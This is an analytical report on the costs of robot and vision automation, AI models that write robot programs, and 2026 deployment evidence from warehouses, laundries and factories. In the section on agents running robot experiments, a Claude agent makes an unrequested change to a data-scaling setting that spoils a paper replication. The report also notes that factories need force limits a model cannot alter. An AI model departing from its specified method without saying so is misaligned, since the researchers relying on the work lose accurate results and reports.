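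If each company had built its own system, automation would have been profitable for work that accounted for only 23% of the pay for these tasks. The engineering alone cost about $1.8 million at first and $243,000 a year afterwards. A bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients would save only about $14,000 a year by automating this. Minimum viable scale is Svanberg and colleagues' term for the amount of work at which a machine's average cost falls to a person's. For the bracket robot, with its $100,000 setup, that is about 1.6 million parts.

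The result depended heavily on setup cost and on how widely each system was used. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share rose from 23% to 49%. If one system could do each task for the whole country, the share rose to 88%. Making the system twice as valuable as a worker raised the share only to 30%.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer estimate by some of the same researchers, also allows companies to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. It found that if each company built its own systems, automation would be cost-effective for 10.8% of vision tasks, measured by pay. Full automation accounted for only 2.4 points of this. If companies in the same industry group shared systems, the total rose to 96.7%. The two estimates use different methods, so the drop from 23% to 10.8% doesn't mean that automation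 became less attractive. The researchers argue that partial automation is often cheapest because the last few points of accuracy cost the most. Likewise, the bracket robot's owner is better off accepting a few minutes of help per hour if eliminating them would cost more than $7,500.

Both studies base their cost estimates on adapting a model to each task. Since 2024, general models have begun to do some vision work with much less adaptation. Boston Dynamics' gauge-reading tool uses one model for many customers, much like the shared service that Svanberg and colleagues expected to spread slowly. They doubted that general models would replace specialised ones, partly because companies keep useful images to themselves. For example, one manufacturer wanted software to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs, which no outside model could have learned to do. A current multimodal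 model could compare such a photograph with pictures from the manufacturer's catalogue, though it might confuse parts that look almost the same.

The high percentages for shared systems don't apply to robots because, unlike a vision model, an arm and its fixtures can't be copied for another customer at almost no extra cost.

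## Lowering the cost of setting up a new task

How much a model lowers the cost of setting up a new task depends on how much of the setup is software, because a model can write software but can't copy a gripper or a fence for the next customer.

### What the money buys

An integrator's bill for the bracket job has six parts: fixtures (including gripper fingers and parts feeders), programming, vision, testing, safety, and, if the robot will run a trained policy, data collection. Safety includes the fence or sensors and a written assessment of how the machine could hurt someone.

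Few companies publish what they pay for each item. According to *Sub-$5,000 Automation Shifts Buyers*, a page from the investor-research firm Sacra, the equipment seller Vention lists pick-and-place systems at roughly $25,000 to $140,000. Safety enclosures alone cost $5,000 to $15,000, more than the $3,000 arms that Physical Intelligence uses. By an old rule of thumb in the trade, a finished installation costs about three times as much as its arm. Cheap arms have probably raised that multiple, because the price of an enclosure doesn't depend on the price of the arm inside it.

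TMTPost's *擎仓机器人30天极速部署欧莱雅产线，轻量化VLA范式突破* (2026), a promotional article, reports that the Chinese company Quic Robot took 30 days to collect data, adapt a small vision-language-action model and get a robot running at a L'Oréal plant in Suzhou. It gives three to six months as normal for custom programs and fixtures. This is weak evidence of how much time the model saved, because it compares one successful project with a range for the whole industry.

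### Why small batches stay manual

In electronics, fast machines place tiny components on circuit boards, and then people do much of the work at benches, where they solder a wire, drive a few screws, add glue and check the alignment. Sacra's *Desktop Dual Arm Bench Automation* describes low-volume products as too variable for large custom automation. ABB, a robot maker, reports a similar difficulty in cable assembly, where a factory has to handle many cable types and connector shapes without lowering its yield, slowing changeovers or reducing its return on investment.

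Suppose a factory makes 2,000 units of a product, and one bench step takes three minutes per unit. That is 100 hours of work, which costs $2,500 at $25 an hour. A robot that works equally fast and costs $9.25 an hour, like the bracket robot with its three minutes of help, would do it for $925. The factory therefore saves money only if it spends less than $1,575 on switching the robot to this product. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that pays for less than 16 hours of an engineer's time, with nothing left for new gripper fingers. If the same order returns every quarter, the factory can reuse the program, and the budget over a year is four times as large.

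The arm, the fence and the camera stay in place between batches, so for such a factory the cost of each changeover matters more than the cost of the first installation.

Parts can also vary within a batch. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) uses the term "variational automation" for jobs in which the robot and workspace stay mostly the same but the objects vary, such as cables that bend differently each time or groceries of different shapes. Each such job still needs its own software.

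### Models as programmers

A multimodal model can do much of this engineering by writing the robot's program, testing it and fixing it. The factory then freezes the program, so the model does its slow reasoning during development instead of on every unit.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models write such programs. The test used seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and handing an object from one arm to the other, with 100 trials of each. In the hardest condition, a model had only basic functions, such as one that outlines a named object in an image and one that calculates joint angles. It had no examples of their use and one attempt at the code. No model matched the human-written programs, which succeeded in 88.5% of trials.

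The comparison favoured the people because seven of the researchers, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, had run and debugged their programs until they worked well, while the models had to use their first draft. Most of the models improved when they could read error messages and try again. They did worse with camera pictures than with text alone, and Fu and colleagues suspect this is because models rarely train on code and pictures of physical work together. The models did better when a second model described in words what had changed in the scene.

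They then built an agent that combined these written descriptions with many parallel drafts of the code and a library of nine functions taken from successful programs. Using only the basic functions, it roughly matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

*ACE-CaP-0* (2026), published in November, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on real robot arms. The model's first job was to write a program that plugs a charger into a socket. The researchers varied the help it received, then froze each program and ran it 30 times:

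| Help during development | Success | Development time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60% | 5.9 hours | 0.86 million |
| Advice and videos of a person's hands, on request | 73.3% | 3.8 hours | 0.75 million |
| Advice and demonstrations with the robot's own arms, on request | 86.7% | 3.7 hours | 0.73 million |
| The same advice and demonstrations, all at the start | 53.3% | 7.2 hours | 1.16 million |
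| Demonstrations at the start, then practice only in simulation | 0% | 3.5 hours | 1.86 million |
| Advice, demonstrations and simulation, all on request | 100% | 2.6 hours | 1.09 million |

The researchers ran each kind of development only once, so luck could explain some of the differences. The 0% result has a clearer cause. The simulated depth camera lacked the real one's blind spot at close range, so the model wrote code that relied on close-range measurements the real camera couldn't make, and the robot couldn't grasp the plug.

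Programs that depend less on raw camera data can keep working when moved from simulation to a real robot. Fu and colleagues trained a small language model in simulation to write programs, using the same vision and motion functions as on the real robot. Its programs lifted a real cube in 84% of 25 trials, compared with 24% before training and 92% for human-written code.

When it could request all three kinds of help, Opus 5.5 wrote programs for eight tasks, and the programs succeeded in 221 of 240 real trials (92.1%). They ran without the model and took one to two and a quarter minutes per attempt. One removed a bottle cap in 27 of 30 trials. Astra, controlling a robot directly, had failed every attempt at the group of tasks that included unscrewing a cap, but the two tests used different bottles and robots.

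Three or four hours of development would fit inside the 16-hour budget above. However, the researchers already had calibrated cameras and working arms, and they did not count the effort of giving demonstrations. People could also reset the scene up to ten times per task for the model's own trials. A program that fails once in 13 attempts would still need someone beside it.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had managed less than a year earlier. The model still struggled to make the dog move a beach ball precisely.

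### MicroFactory and the $300 screw feeder

MicroFactory, a start-up, puts two small arms with interchangeable tools inside a box that fits on a desk. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported a price of about $5,000. The box does part of the setup in advance, because it fixes the lighting and camera positions and makes the machine safer to work beside.

In October 2026 its founder, Igor Kulakov, reported that a robot at one customer had assembled electronics for an hour and a half by itself without an error. According to TMTPost's *通用大模型正在重做机器人的研发与交付* (2026), agents built on models such as Claude Opus and GPT-6 Astra worked out the task, chose the control methods and wrote the vision and control code. That code did the repetitive work, and a general model was used again only when something happened that the code didn't cover.

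The team also simplified the job. Jigs, which are frames that hold or guide a part, helped the robot separate loose parts, turn them over and take a new grip. For screws, the team bought an automatic feeder for about $300, roughly what three hours of an engineer's time would cost at the rate above. Like the tray of brackets, a feeder presents every screw in the same place, so the robot doesn't have to find one in a heap. It is also likely to fail less often than a program for finding loose screws. Feeders are an established product, and Assembly Magazine notes that Bright Machines' robot cells accept vibrating bowls and other feeders from outside suppliers.

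MicroFactory's customers pay for the general model while they set up a line or change the process. A local model then runs the job, and the machine's price includes a five-year licence for that model. For work that needs constant reasoning, a customer can have the general model control the robot directly, which is slower and uses more tokens.

The 90-minute run shows that this method can produce working automation for a real customer's product. It is weak evidence of reliability. If a robot makes *r* errors an hour on average, at random times, then

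chance of an error-free run of *t* hours = e^(−*rt*)

A robot that failed once an hour on average would complete 90 minutes without an error 22% of the time, and one that failed twice an hour would do so 5% of the time. The run is therefore good evidence only that the robot makes fewer than about two errors an hour. *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (CnTechPost, 2026) reports that a robot at a tablet factory in Nanchang completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours. By the same reasoning, that run suggests an error rate below about one in 760 tasks. Both results come from companies that could choose which run to publicise.

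For a factory that makes small batches, a better test than an error-free run would be the number of hours between the arrival of a new product and the first good unit, and whether that number is still low for the tenth new product. An error-free run doesn't show how long setup took.

### Agents that run robot experiments

Some tasks need a trained policy, and much of the setup is then preparing data, training, and comparing versions on the robot. Poke & Wiggle, a company that runs a testing platform for robot research, gave this work to Claude Opus 5.5. The agent tried to reproduce the main findings of ten recent papers, doing the work from reading each paper to requesting trials on real robots. Staff prepared the workstations, put objects back after each attempt and checked quality, while researchers reviewed the methods.

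In one replication, the agent compared two ways of giving a policy its camera images. The policy succeeded in about 3.3% of trials when it received a single summary of the whole image, and in 25.6% when it received separate information about each part. The original finding held, but the better policy still failed in about three of every four trials, which is too often for practical work.

The agent had more trouble replicating a method called DSD, in which a policy represents the direction and size of movements separately. Researchers rescale movements to a standard range before training. The paper mapped the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded movements to the ends of that range, but the agent used the 0.1st and 99.9th. DSD then succeeded in 45.3% of trials and the ordinary method in 46.0%, so DSD's benefit disappeared. When researchers told the agent to restore the paper's setting,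 DSD again scored 45.3%, but the ordinary method fell to 32.0%.

The agent's small, unrequested change spoiled the replication, but it also raised the ordinary method's score by 14 points, making that method work as well as the new one. A company choosing a method for its own robot would want to know this, and would also want a record of every setting the agent had changed, which Poke & Wiggle kept.

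The agent made ordinary repairs quickly. After ten failed trials in a row, it read the logs, found a fault in code it had changed itself, undid the change and restarted the test, all within 35 minutes. It also connected, trained and tested Microsoft's robot model Rho by the day after it received the job, and the robot poured screws successfully in 87% of attempts. These figures come from the company. TMTPost concludes that once agents write and debug the software, progress depends on robot time, resetting the scene and reliable evaluation.

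Other projects are trying to reduce those limits. *ENPIRE*, an NVIDIA project from June 2026, has coding agents repeat a cycle of resetting, trying, checking and revising on real robots. *Cléo* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a simulation, generates data in it and trains a fast policy for a real robot, with no human demonstrations of the task. This could remove most of the data collection from setup. However, O'Shei (2026) argues in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* that the work then moves to checking whether the policy can handle real friction and sensor noise, which still requires physical hardware.

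### What no model shortens

Even when a model writes the program quickly, showing that the robot is reliable takes time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a factory needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. That would take the bracket robot 20 hours at 150 parts an hour. A robot that needs two minutes per attempt would take 100 hours, which is how long a person would need to finish the whole batch of 2,000 units. Repairing the program can introduce new faults, so some of the testing has to be redone. Simulation can find many faults beforehand, and a factory can sell good units made during the test if someone inspects them. But NVIDIA still describes real-world testing as expensive, slow and hard to reproduce.

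*Fabrica*, a research system from MIT, automatically plans the order of assembly, the grips and the movements from the shapes of the parts, and designs custom fixtures to hold the pieces. But somebody still has to make each fixture, mount it and replace it when it wears out.

A person still has to take responsibility for approving a task as safe. A model can draft the safety assessment, and a closed box like MicroFactory's lets a company reuse much of it from one product to the next. A hot soldering iron or a blade would still require a new assessment. If a model can rewrite the program after approval, the factory also needs speed and force limits that the model can't change.

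If programming and vision made up 40% of the bracket workshop's $100,000 setup cost, a model that did both for free would cut that cost to $60,000. The robot would still cost slightly more per bracket than a person, because it breaks even at a setup cost of $57,000. A factory that already has the arm, cameras and enclosure could save a much larger share of the cost of each changeover, as long as the next product doesn't need many new fixtures or a week of testing.

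## What early deployments show

The workshop that feeds brackets to a press is imaginary, so its costs show only which numbers matter. In 2026, several companies published real numbers from robots that pack orders, fold customers' laundry or load machines in working factories. These are the best available test of premise 4, that a robot can be reliable and cheap enough to pay for itself, though most of them come from companies that sell the robots.

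### Questions to ask about a deployment claim

- Who measured it? A supplier can choose which week, site or task to report. A customer has less reason to flatter the robot, though customers who announce a partnership share in the publicity.
- Was it a pilot or a deployment? The supplier's engineers often stand beside a pilot. In a deployment, the customer is relying on the robot to get the work done.
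- Did it cover one task or many? A result for one kind of fabric may not hold for the next.
- How long did it run? A single good shift can be luck.
- How much did people help, and what counted as help? A warehouse robot can put the right item in the right box 99.99% of the time and still stop every hour until someone frees a stuck bag.

A robot may succeed because its model interprets the scene well, or because it has a better gripper, a very narrow task or a person watching through its cameras. The argument about visual reasoning depends partly on which of these made the job possible.

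### Warehouses

Nomagic has some of the best evidence. Its robots were already picking and packing for Brack.Alltron, Switzerland's second-largest e-commerce platform, when Nomagic (2026) announced in May that a vision-language-action model was working in the retailer's live warehouse. Kahn reports that Nomagic used the model only for the most common situations in which a robot got stuck and called for help. The model roughly halved interventions. Brack.Alltron pays for the robots and relies on them, but Nomagic did the measuring, counted only the interventions that the robot caused, and did not report the original rate.

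The starting rate matters because the retailer's owner, Roland Brack, says the robots now work through nights and Sundays, when few people are around to help. A robot that got stuck at random about once every four hours would get through an eight-hour night without help 14% of the time. If it got stuck half as often, that would rise to 37%, but on most nights someone would still have to free the robot or it would stand idle until morning.

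Nomagic added the model to robots that were already working there, so better hardware probably doesn't explain the gain. It is harder to tell whether visual reasoning does. The model learned from the robots' own picks, and a policy trained on the same picks but not built on a multimodal model might have done as well. Nomagic also concedes that its models don't reach 99.9% success without support from its older software.

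Ultra's order-packing robots are also deployed, but with more help from people. They run Physical Intelligence's π0.6 at customers' packing stations. Ultra's account, which Physical Intelligence published, includes a continuous video of a full shift at 96.4% autonomy but doesn't define autonomy. If it means the share of working time, a person was in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it means the share of items packed without help, a robot that packs 150 items an hour would have needed help with about 43 of 1,200. At two minutes each, that help would take almost an hour and a half. Ultra presumably also picked a good shift to film.

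Ultra saw success rates and speed improve with each generation of the model, which supports premise 1, that software was limiting the robots. Ultra also says π0.6 follows instructions more closely, so it can split the job into small steps and rearrange them to suit a customer's workflow, the kind of saving expected under premise 2. But the service depends on a remote team that steps in when the model fails. Without that team, a few dozen items per shift might go out wrong or not at all, which few shops would accept.

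In a third case, PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026) reports that MS Direct, a Swiss logistics firm that moves more than 32 million items a year, has deployed a picking robot from the German company Sereact that needs no training for each new product. The robot reportedly paid for itself in nine months. If it cost $100,000, an illustrative price, it would have had to save about $11,000 a month. At $25 an hour, that is about 440 hours of work, or nearly three full-time jobs. Swiss wages are higher, so fewer hours would be enough, but the robot would probably still have to work well beyond a single shift.

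The Chinese robot maker Geek+ reports even better performance, on weaker evidence. According to 梦瑶 (2026), in *机器人干活，AI当厂长！这家巨头要造下一代自主智能仓*, the company's picking station worked twice as fast as a person in a pilot at Schneider Electric's Shanghai logistics centre, with accuracy above 99.99%. The article reads like promotion and gives no running time. Confirming that accuracy would take about 30,000 picks without a mistake. The figure probably measures only whether the right item reached the right order, not how often someone had to help.

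Digit, a humanoid robot from the US company Agility Robotics, has been in commercial use for nearly three years. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, writes that it has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) at a GXO Logistics warehouse in Georgia, which Sellers considers a small volume for a large distribution centre. Agility also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Digit had moved about 25,000 totes at sites of the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% accuracy, which means about 500 went wrong in some way. This filing deserves more trust than a press release because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in it.

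Totes are standard boxes, so moving them needs little visual reasoning. Digit's main advantage is a body that fits into places built for people. Companies pay about $500,000 to try it, which would buy 20,000 hours of work at $25 an hour, or about ten years from one full-time worker. They are paying to learn about humanoids and can't expect the trial to save them money.

### Laundry

Weave's laundromat robots handle clothes, which vary much more than totes. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the training of its base model, interventions per load fell by half, and the number of times the robot missed its grip twice or more in a row fell by 42%. Weave measured these results itself and doesn't say how many loads it compared. If there were only a few, luck could account for part of the gain.

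Weave's remote specialists correct the robots until the folds are presentable. Customers get neatly folded clothes however much help the robot needed, so their satisfaction isn't evidence that the robots can work autonomously. This lets Weave sell a service before its robots can do the job alone, and the corrections can become training data.

The extra recordings showed the same kind of robot doing the same job, so they probably improved its handling of cloth more than its reasoning about images. A newer base model also increased the share of time that the robots worked by themselves. Neither comparison shows how much the model learned from web images and how much it learned from moving cloth.

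### Factories

BMW's trial of humanoid robots in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is the longest in a car factory for which figures exist. Sellers reports that over 11 months, Figure 02 robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and worked on the production of more than 30,000 cars. That is about three parts per car and 8,000 a month. At the pace of Agibot's best-known trial, 2,283 tasks in eight hours, one robot would handle 90,000 parts in about 40 shifts. The BMW robots must have been slower, worked only part of each day, or waited for the production line to need more parts.

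Fixed robot arms have loaded metal parts for decades, so BMW learned mainly that a humanoid could work in an existing car plant. It describes the robots as a supplement to its other automation. The published figures don't include a success rate or the number of interventions, so outsiders can't calculate what each part cost to load.

There are more useful numbers for a smaller deployment in Hangzhou. Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) summarizes Chinese press reports on the car-parts maker Zhaofeng, where 15 humanoids from Leju Robotics take more than ten types of part, such as wheel bearings, out of wire-mesh bins and load them into machine tools. The two companies say the robots produced more than 60,000 parts in over two months, with a stable success rate of 98%.

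The companies don't explain what counts as a success. If a person has to deal with every failure, a robot that takes 40 seconds per part needs help about once every 33 minutes. With all 15 robots running, someone would have to step in about every two and a quarter minutes, which is close to a full-time job.

The robots also can't have worked many hours. If each part needed one loading, 60,000 parts at 40 seconds each come to about 670 hours of work, or 45 hours per robot over more than two months. The companies put the running time at about 1,000 hours in total. If that figure covers the whole group, each robot worked for about an hour a day.

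Zhaofeng already has fixed arms, some of them faster than the humanoids. It wants humanoids for export orders of spare parts, which may be only 250 to 300 sets and involve frequent changes between products. Setup costs are hardest to recover on such small batches. Leju has split the loading job into more than 30 ready-made modules that can be combined without low-level programming, and says this cuts development from months to weeks. The robots need vision to find loose parts in a bin, but the setup savings seem to come largely from reusing modules within one narrow job.

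Agibot's G2 has shown that a wheeled robot with two arms can work fast. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that it worked for eight hours without an error at an electronics manufacturer, taking about 12.6 seconds per task. On a line that makes seat-belt components, the G2 tapped a hole (cut a screw thread into it) in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for a worker. The 12.9 seconds appears to be its best time, and its average may be slower.

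Aitu, an intelligent sewing company in Zhejiang, is testing robots that separate, lift and align pieces of fabric at several Chinese clothing manufacturers. It reports that, for one product category and one type of fabric, the robots separated the pieces successfully 97% of the time and more than 98% of the resulting sewing met quality standards. At three pieces a minute, a 97% success rate would mean about five failures an hour. A worker at the next machine could fix those quickly, but the factory would have to keep a worker there.

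Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. Unlike MS Direct's nine months, this is a forecast, and it assumes the robot stays useful for that long. Clothing factories change fabrics, and a robot trained on one material may struggle with another. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu, because too much force deforms it and too little lets it slip. A model with better visual reasoning might choose a better place to grip, but controlling the force depends on touch and practice. For now, Aitu's robots seem to work because the task is narrow.

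### How fast the robots are

BMW hasn't given a cycle time for its humanoids. Ulrich Wieland, a logistics vice-president there, told the New York Times that "they're still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. For some other robots, the companies have published enough for a comparison:

| Robot and job | Robot | Person | Robot's output compared with a person's |
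|---|---|---|---|
| Leju humanoids loading machine tools | 35–40 seconds per part | about 15 seconds | about 40% |
| Amazon's arm stowing goods on shelves | 224 items an hour | 243 items an hour | 92% |
| G2 tapping seat-belt components | 12.9 seconds at best | about 18 seconds | up to 140% |
| Geek+ picking station, pilot | no figure | no figure | 200% |

The machines that match or beat people do one job at one station. The humanoids at Zhaofeng, which work at 15 stations and handle more than ten kinds of part, are the slowest in the table. Zhaofeng's chairman thinks they will have to get close to 15 seconds before the company uses many more of them, and expects that within six months to a year.

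A slow robot can still do a full day's work if it runs longer. At 40% of a person's speed, it needs 20 hours to match an eight-hour shift. That works for a batch of parts waiting in a bin, but not for a car body that moves on after a minute. The robot must also run almost unattended, since the labor saving disappears if someone has to stay all night to help it.

Some engineers think building robots in human shape wastes money. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the same newspaper that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs. The G2 moves on wheels, which may partly explain why it does better than most two-legged robots in these comparisons.

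### Which kinds of new use have appeared

Most of these cases add variation to an existing job or bring it to more sites. Only a few are jobs that no robot did before:

| Case | How it widens the range | What probably made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nomagic at Brack.Alltron | More variation | A policy trained on the robots' own picks, with older software as a check |
| Sereact at MS Direct | More variation | A model that needs no training for each product |
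| Leju at Zhaofeng | More variation, in small batches | Reusable skills for one narrow job, and a customer who accepts slow work |
| Agility's Digit | More sites | A body that fits workplaces built for people |
| Agibot's G2 | More sites | Narrow, repetitive tasks |
| Ultra's order packing | A new job at first, then more sites | A general model and remote helpers |
| Weave's laundry folding | A new job, or nearly new | A general model, data from the same job and remote helpers |
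| Aitu's fabric handling | A new job, still on trial | One type of fabric |

Figure's work at BMW doesn't fit well anywhere, because it put a new type of machine on an old robot job.

Sereact is the best example of a general ability replacing setup work, if its robot picks unfamiliar products as described. Nomagic's case is similar, though its model handles only the difficult minority of picks. The newer jobs depend more on people. Ultra and Weave have remote teams, and Aitu has kept the variation low. Two of these three jobs involve cloth, which programmers found very hard to handle with written rules, so learned movement probably matters at least as much as visual reasoning in those two jobs.

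None of the companies has published the experiment that would separate these causes. That experiment would keep the robot, the task and the robot data the same, and change only the multimodal model the policy is built on.

### Where the humanoids went

Shipments of humanoids rose about fourfold or more in the first half of 2026, but the organisations that count them disagree about both the number and the use. Three of the estimates are for the whole world, and the fourth is for China alone:

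| Who counted | Shipments, January to June 2026 | Where the robots went |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | Over 70% to industrial and commercial uses |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | Over 60% to entertainment, data production and research; 19% to service and guidance; 13% to manufacturing; 5% to warehouses and logistics |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | About 69% to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centres |
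| China's Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | over 40,000 from China | No breakdown reported |

These figures come from TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026), and Counterpoint Research (2026).

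Definitions probably explain some of the disagreement, since whoever is counting has to decide whether a small or wheeled robot is a humanoid. The 2025 counts have the same problem. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids, the research firm Omdia more than 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), and IDC about 18,500. But counts for individual makers also differ. Estimates for Unitree in the first half of 2026 range from roughly 5,000 to more than 7,000.

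The reported uses appear to conflict, but Smart Analytics Global may count as commercial some robots that Counterpoint lists under entertainment. Agibot's small X2, for example, is popular in China's rental market for performances, and a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer. Counterpoint's categories are more useful for judging physical work. Its 18% share for factories and warehouses is about 4,000 robots, while factories install roughly 300,000 industrial robots in six months at the 2025 rate.

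In the government data centres, people operate robots to record training data. Xinhua describes one in Cixi with 40 robots and an expected 90 hours or more of effective training a day, or just over two hours per robot. The Chinese government also has a programme to move humanoids from testing into real operation, and aims to build the capacity to deploy them on a scale of 10,000 by the end of the year. Sales that depend on public money or public targets are weak evidence that the robots pay for themselves.

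The share of humanoid robots going to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and data centres has fallen from IDC's figure of 83.8% in 2025, as more go into other work. The average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. Counterpoint's latest count, reported in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), is more than 38,000 robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Shops, amusement parks and public transport drove the growth in the third quarter. Agibot may have almost 1,000 robots in the Chimelong amusement parks by the end of the year, while factory and warehouse use is still mostly experimental.

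Hospitality robots were greeting visitors before humanoids took on the job. The pharmacy robots made by the Chinese company Galbot are a better example of a new use. Galbot's joint pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan has moved from a pilot into regular operation.

### Plans that depend on trials

GXO and the Texas company Apptronik have announced one of the largest plans for humanoids in warehouses. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that they intend to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, starting in North America in late 2027. Trials in working warehouses must first meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. The jobs include picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes.

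"Up to 1,000" sets no minimum, and GXO can stop if the trials disappoint. The conditions are sensible, and they show how much remains to be proved, since the two companies have worked together since 2024 and GXO also has experience with Digit. GXO's insistence on trials may reflect what it has learned about how far humanoids are from ordinary work.

Audi's project is at an earlier stage. In its Production Lab in Ingolstadt, wheeled humanoids from the Munich company Agile Robots take car parts from bins and arrange them in the order assembly workers need them. Audi's logistics operation as a whole currently involves about a million picks a day, but the announcement gave no speed or error rate for the robots and no date for wider use. Le Fil Robotique treats the project as a laboratory pilot.

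Sorting parts this way would be a good test of visual reasoning, because the parts vary in shape, packaging and position, and some bend. Conventional robots do it badly. If Audi publishes the cost per pick alongside that of its current methods, the result will be more informative than most of the factory cases above.

### Trials that ended and failures nobody announces

Figure retired its robots after they had worked at BMW for 11 months. That could mean the trial had served its purpose and a newer model was ready, or that the robots weren't worth keeping. BMW continued with humanoids, but the work was still a trial after the robots had handled more than 90,000 parts. In August 2026, a Figure robot in Spartanburg was moving components from containers into trolleys, and BMW is testing another company's humanoid in Leipzig.

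Companies rarely publish trials that went badly, so a study by Siemens engineers is especially useful. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how they adapted Physical Intelligence's π0.5 to one job at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile, push it into the space left in a cardboard box, and make sure nothing stuck out, so that the box would close flat.

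They began in a laboratory, where they collected about 900 demonstrations and found a method that a person could perform consistently by remote control. They had to give up shaking the bag to settle its contents and curling it to fit the space, both of which a packer does naturally. In about two weeks at the factory, they recorded another 2,535 demonstrations, roughly ten hours in total. They started with easy arrangements of bags, moved on to harder ones, and also recorded recoveries from mistakes. The robot needed custom fingertips, extra lights and fixtures to hold the box and the bin in place.

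The final success rates "did not meet expectations", and the paper doesn't state them. It does give the percentage of failures that involved each type of mistake in two tests under realistic conditions, each with a pile of 30 bags. These percentages fit 13 failures per test, which would mean a success rate of just under 60%. They also fit 26 failures, but that seems unlikely because the team required at least 70% success in the easier rounds before moving on.

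In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. Sometimes the policy missed a small part or one hidden under the manual, and sometimes it detected the part but couldn't push it in. In 23% it picked up several bags at once because it couldn't distinguish one transparent bag from the next. Many failures began with a poor camera view. A supervisor with better visual reasoning might have caught a protruding cable, but only if the cable was visible to a camera. The study counts against premise 2 in this case, because a general model still needed weeks of preparation for one task. However, the study used a 2025 model, and a newer one might need less.

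If factories publish only their best results, readers will overestimate how well robots work, even when every published number is accurate. Suppose 20 factories each test the same robot on 50 attempts, and its true success rate is 90%. There is about a 50% chance that at least one factory records 49 or 50 successes. If only that factory issues a press release, readers will believe that the robot succeeds at least 98% of the time.

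Suppliers have strong reasons to publicise their best results because many are raising money. Agility prepared its filing for a planned stock market listing. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics has shelved its listing and that Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of listings by humanoid robot companies. Customers have little reason to publicise failures, because a failed pilot embarrasses the manager who approved it and may reveal to competitors what the factory is trying to do.

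Companies can cherry-pick a good shift more easily than repeat orders, because customers have seen a robot's bad days by the time they decide whether to buy another. The most useful number would be the share of all installed robots, including those returned, that customers still use a year after installation. Nomagic, Ultra and Weave could each publish this figure without naming customers.

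## Why it is hard to forecast which uses will be large

Even if every supplier published the share of its robots still in use after a year, the figures would cover only uses that somebody had already tried. To say which uses will be large in ten years, a forecaster has to predict what robots will be able to do, what each task will cost, and what people will pay for. Many predictions about robots address only the first of these.

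### Capability, cost and demand

Forecasts of capability, cost and demand need different evidence. For a robot that folds laundry at home, tests in rented homes help show what it can do, while the price of its arms, the hours of remote help it needs and the life of its grippers help show what it will cost. Neither kind of evidence shows how many families want the robot, which may depend on whether they have room for it or mind having a camera in the bedroom.

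Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laundry robot has an 80% chance of being able to do the job by 2035, a 40% chance of being cheap enough if it can, and a 25% chance of selling widely if it is cheap enough. The chance of a large new use is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 8%. If an experiment proved that the robot would be able to do the job by 2035, that chance would rise only to 10%.

The economist Nathan Rosenberg gives Concorde as an example in his 1996 essay *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. Concorde was a spectacular technical success but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars.

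Language models had a similar gap in 2025 between what they seemed able to do and what they earned. Patel estimated that AI companies' combined revenue was $20 billion to $30 billion a year, about a thousandth of his estimate for all knowledge work, although he thought the models could do much of that work. He asked Sergey Levine whether robots would reach the same share of physical work within five years. Levine had just given a date for capable household robots, but said he wasn't prepared to name a percentage.

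Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many bad predictions on jumping between processes that run at different speeds. He thinks a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs another 20 years to spread, hardware needs longer, and reshaping an economy takes more than 50, while hype can build within months. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and in 2026 robotaxis were still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco.

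### Why nobody foresaw the laser's uses

Rosenberg is mainly interested in technologies that worked but whose uses still surprised the people who knew them best. For example, Bell, the American telephone company, employed some of the laser's inventors, but its patent department at first refused to patent the laser, arguing that light waves had never been important to communications.

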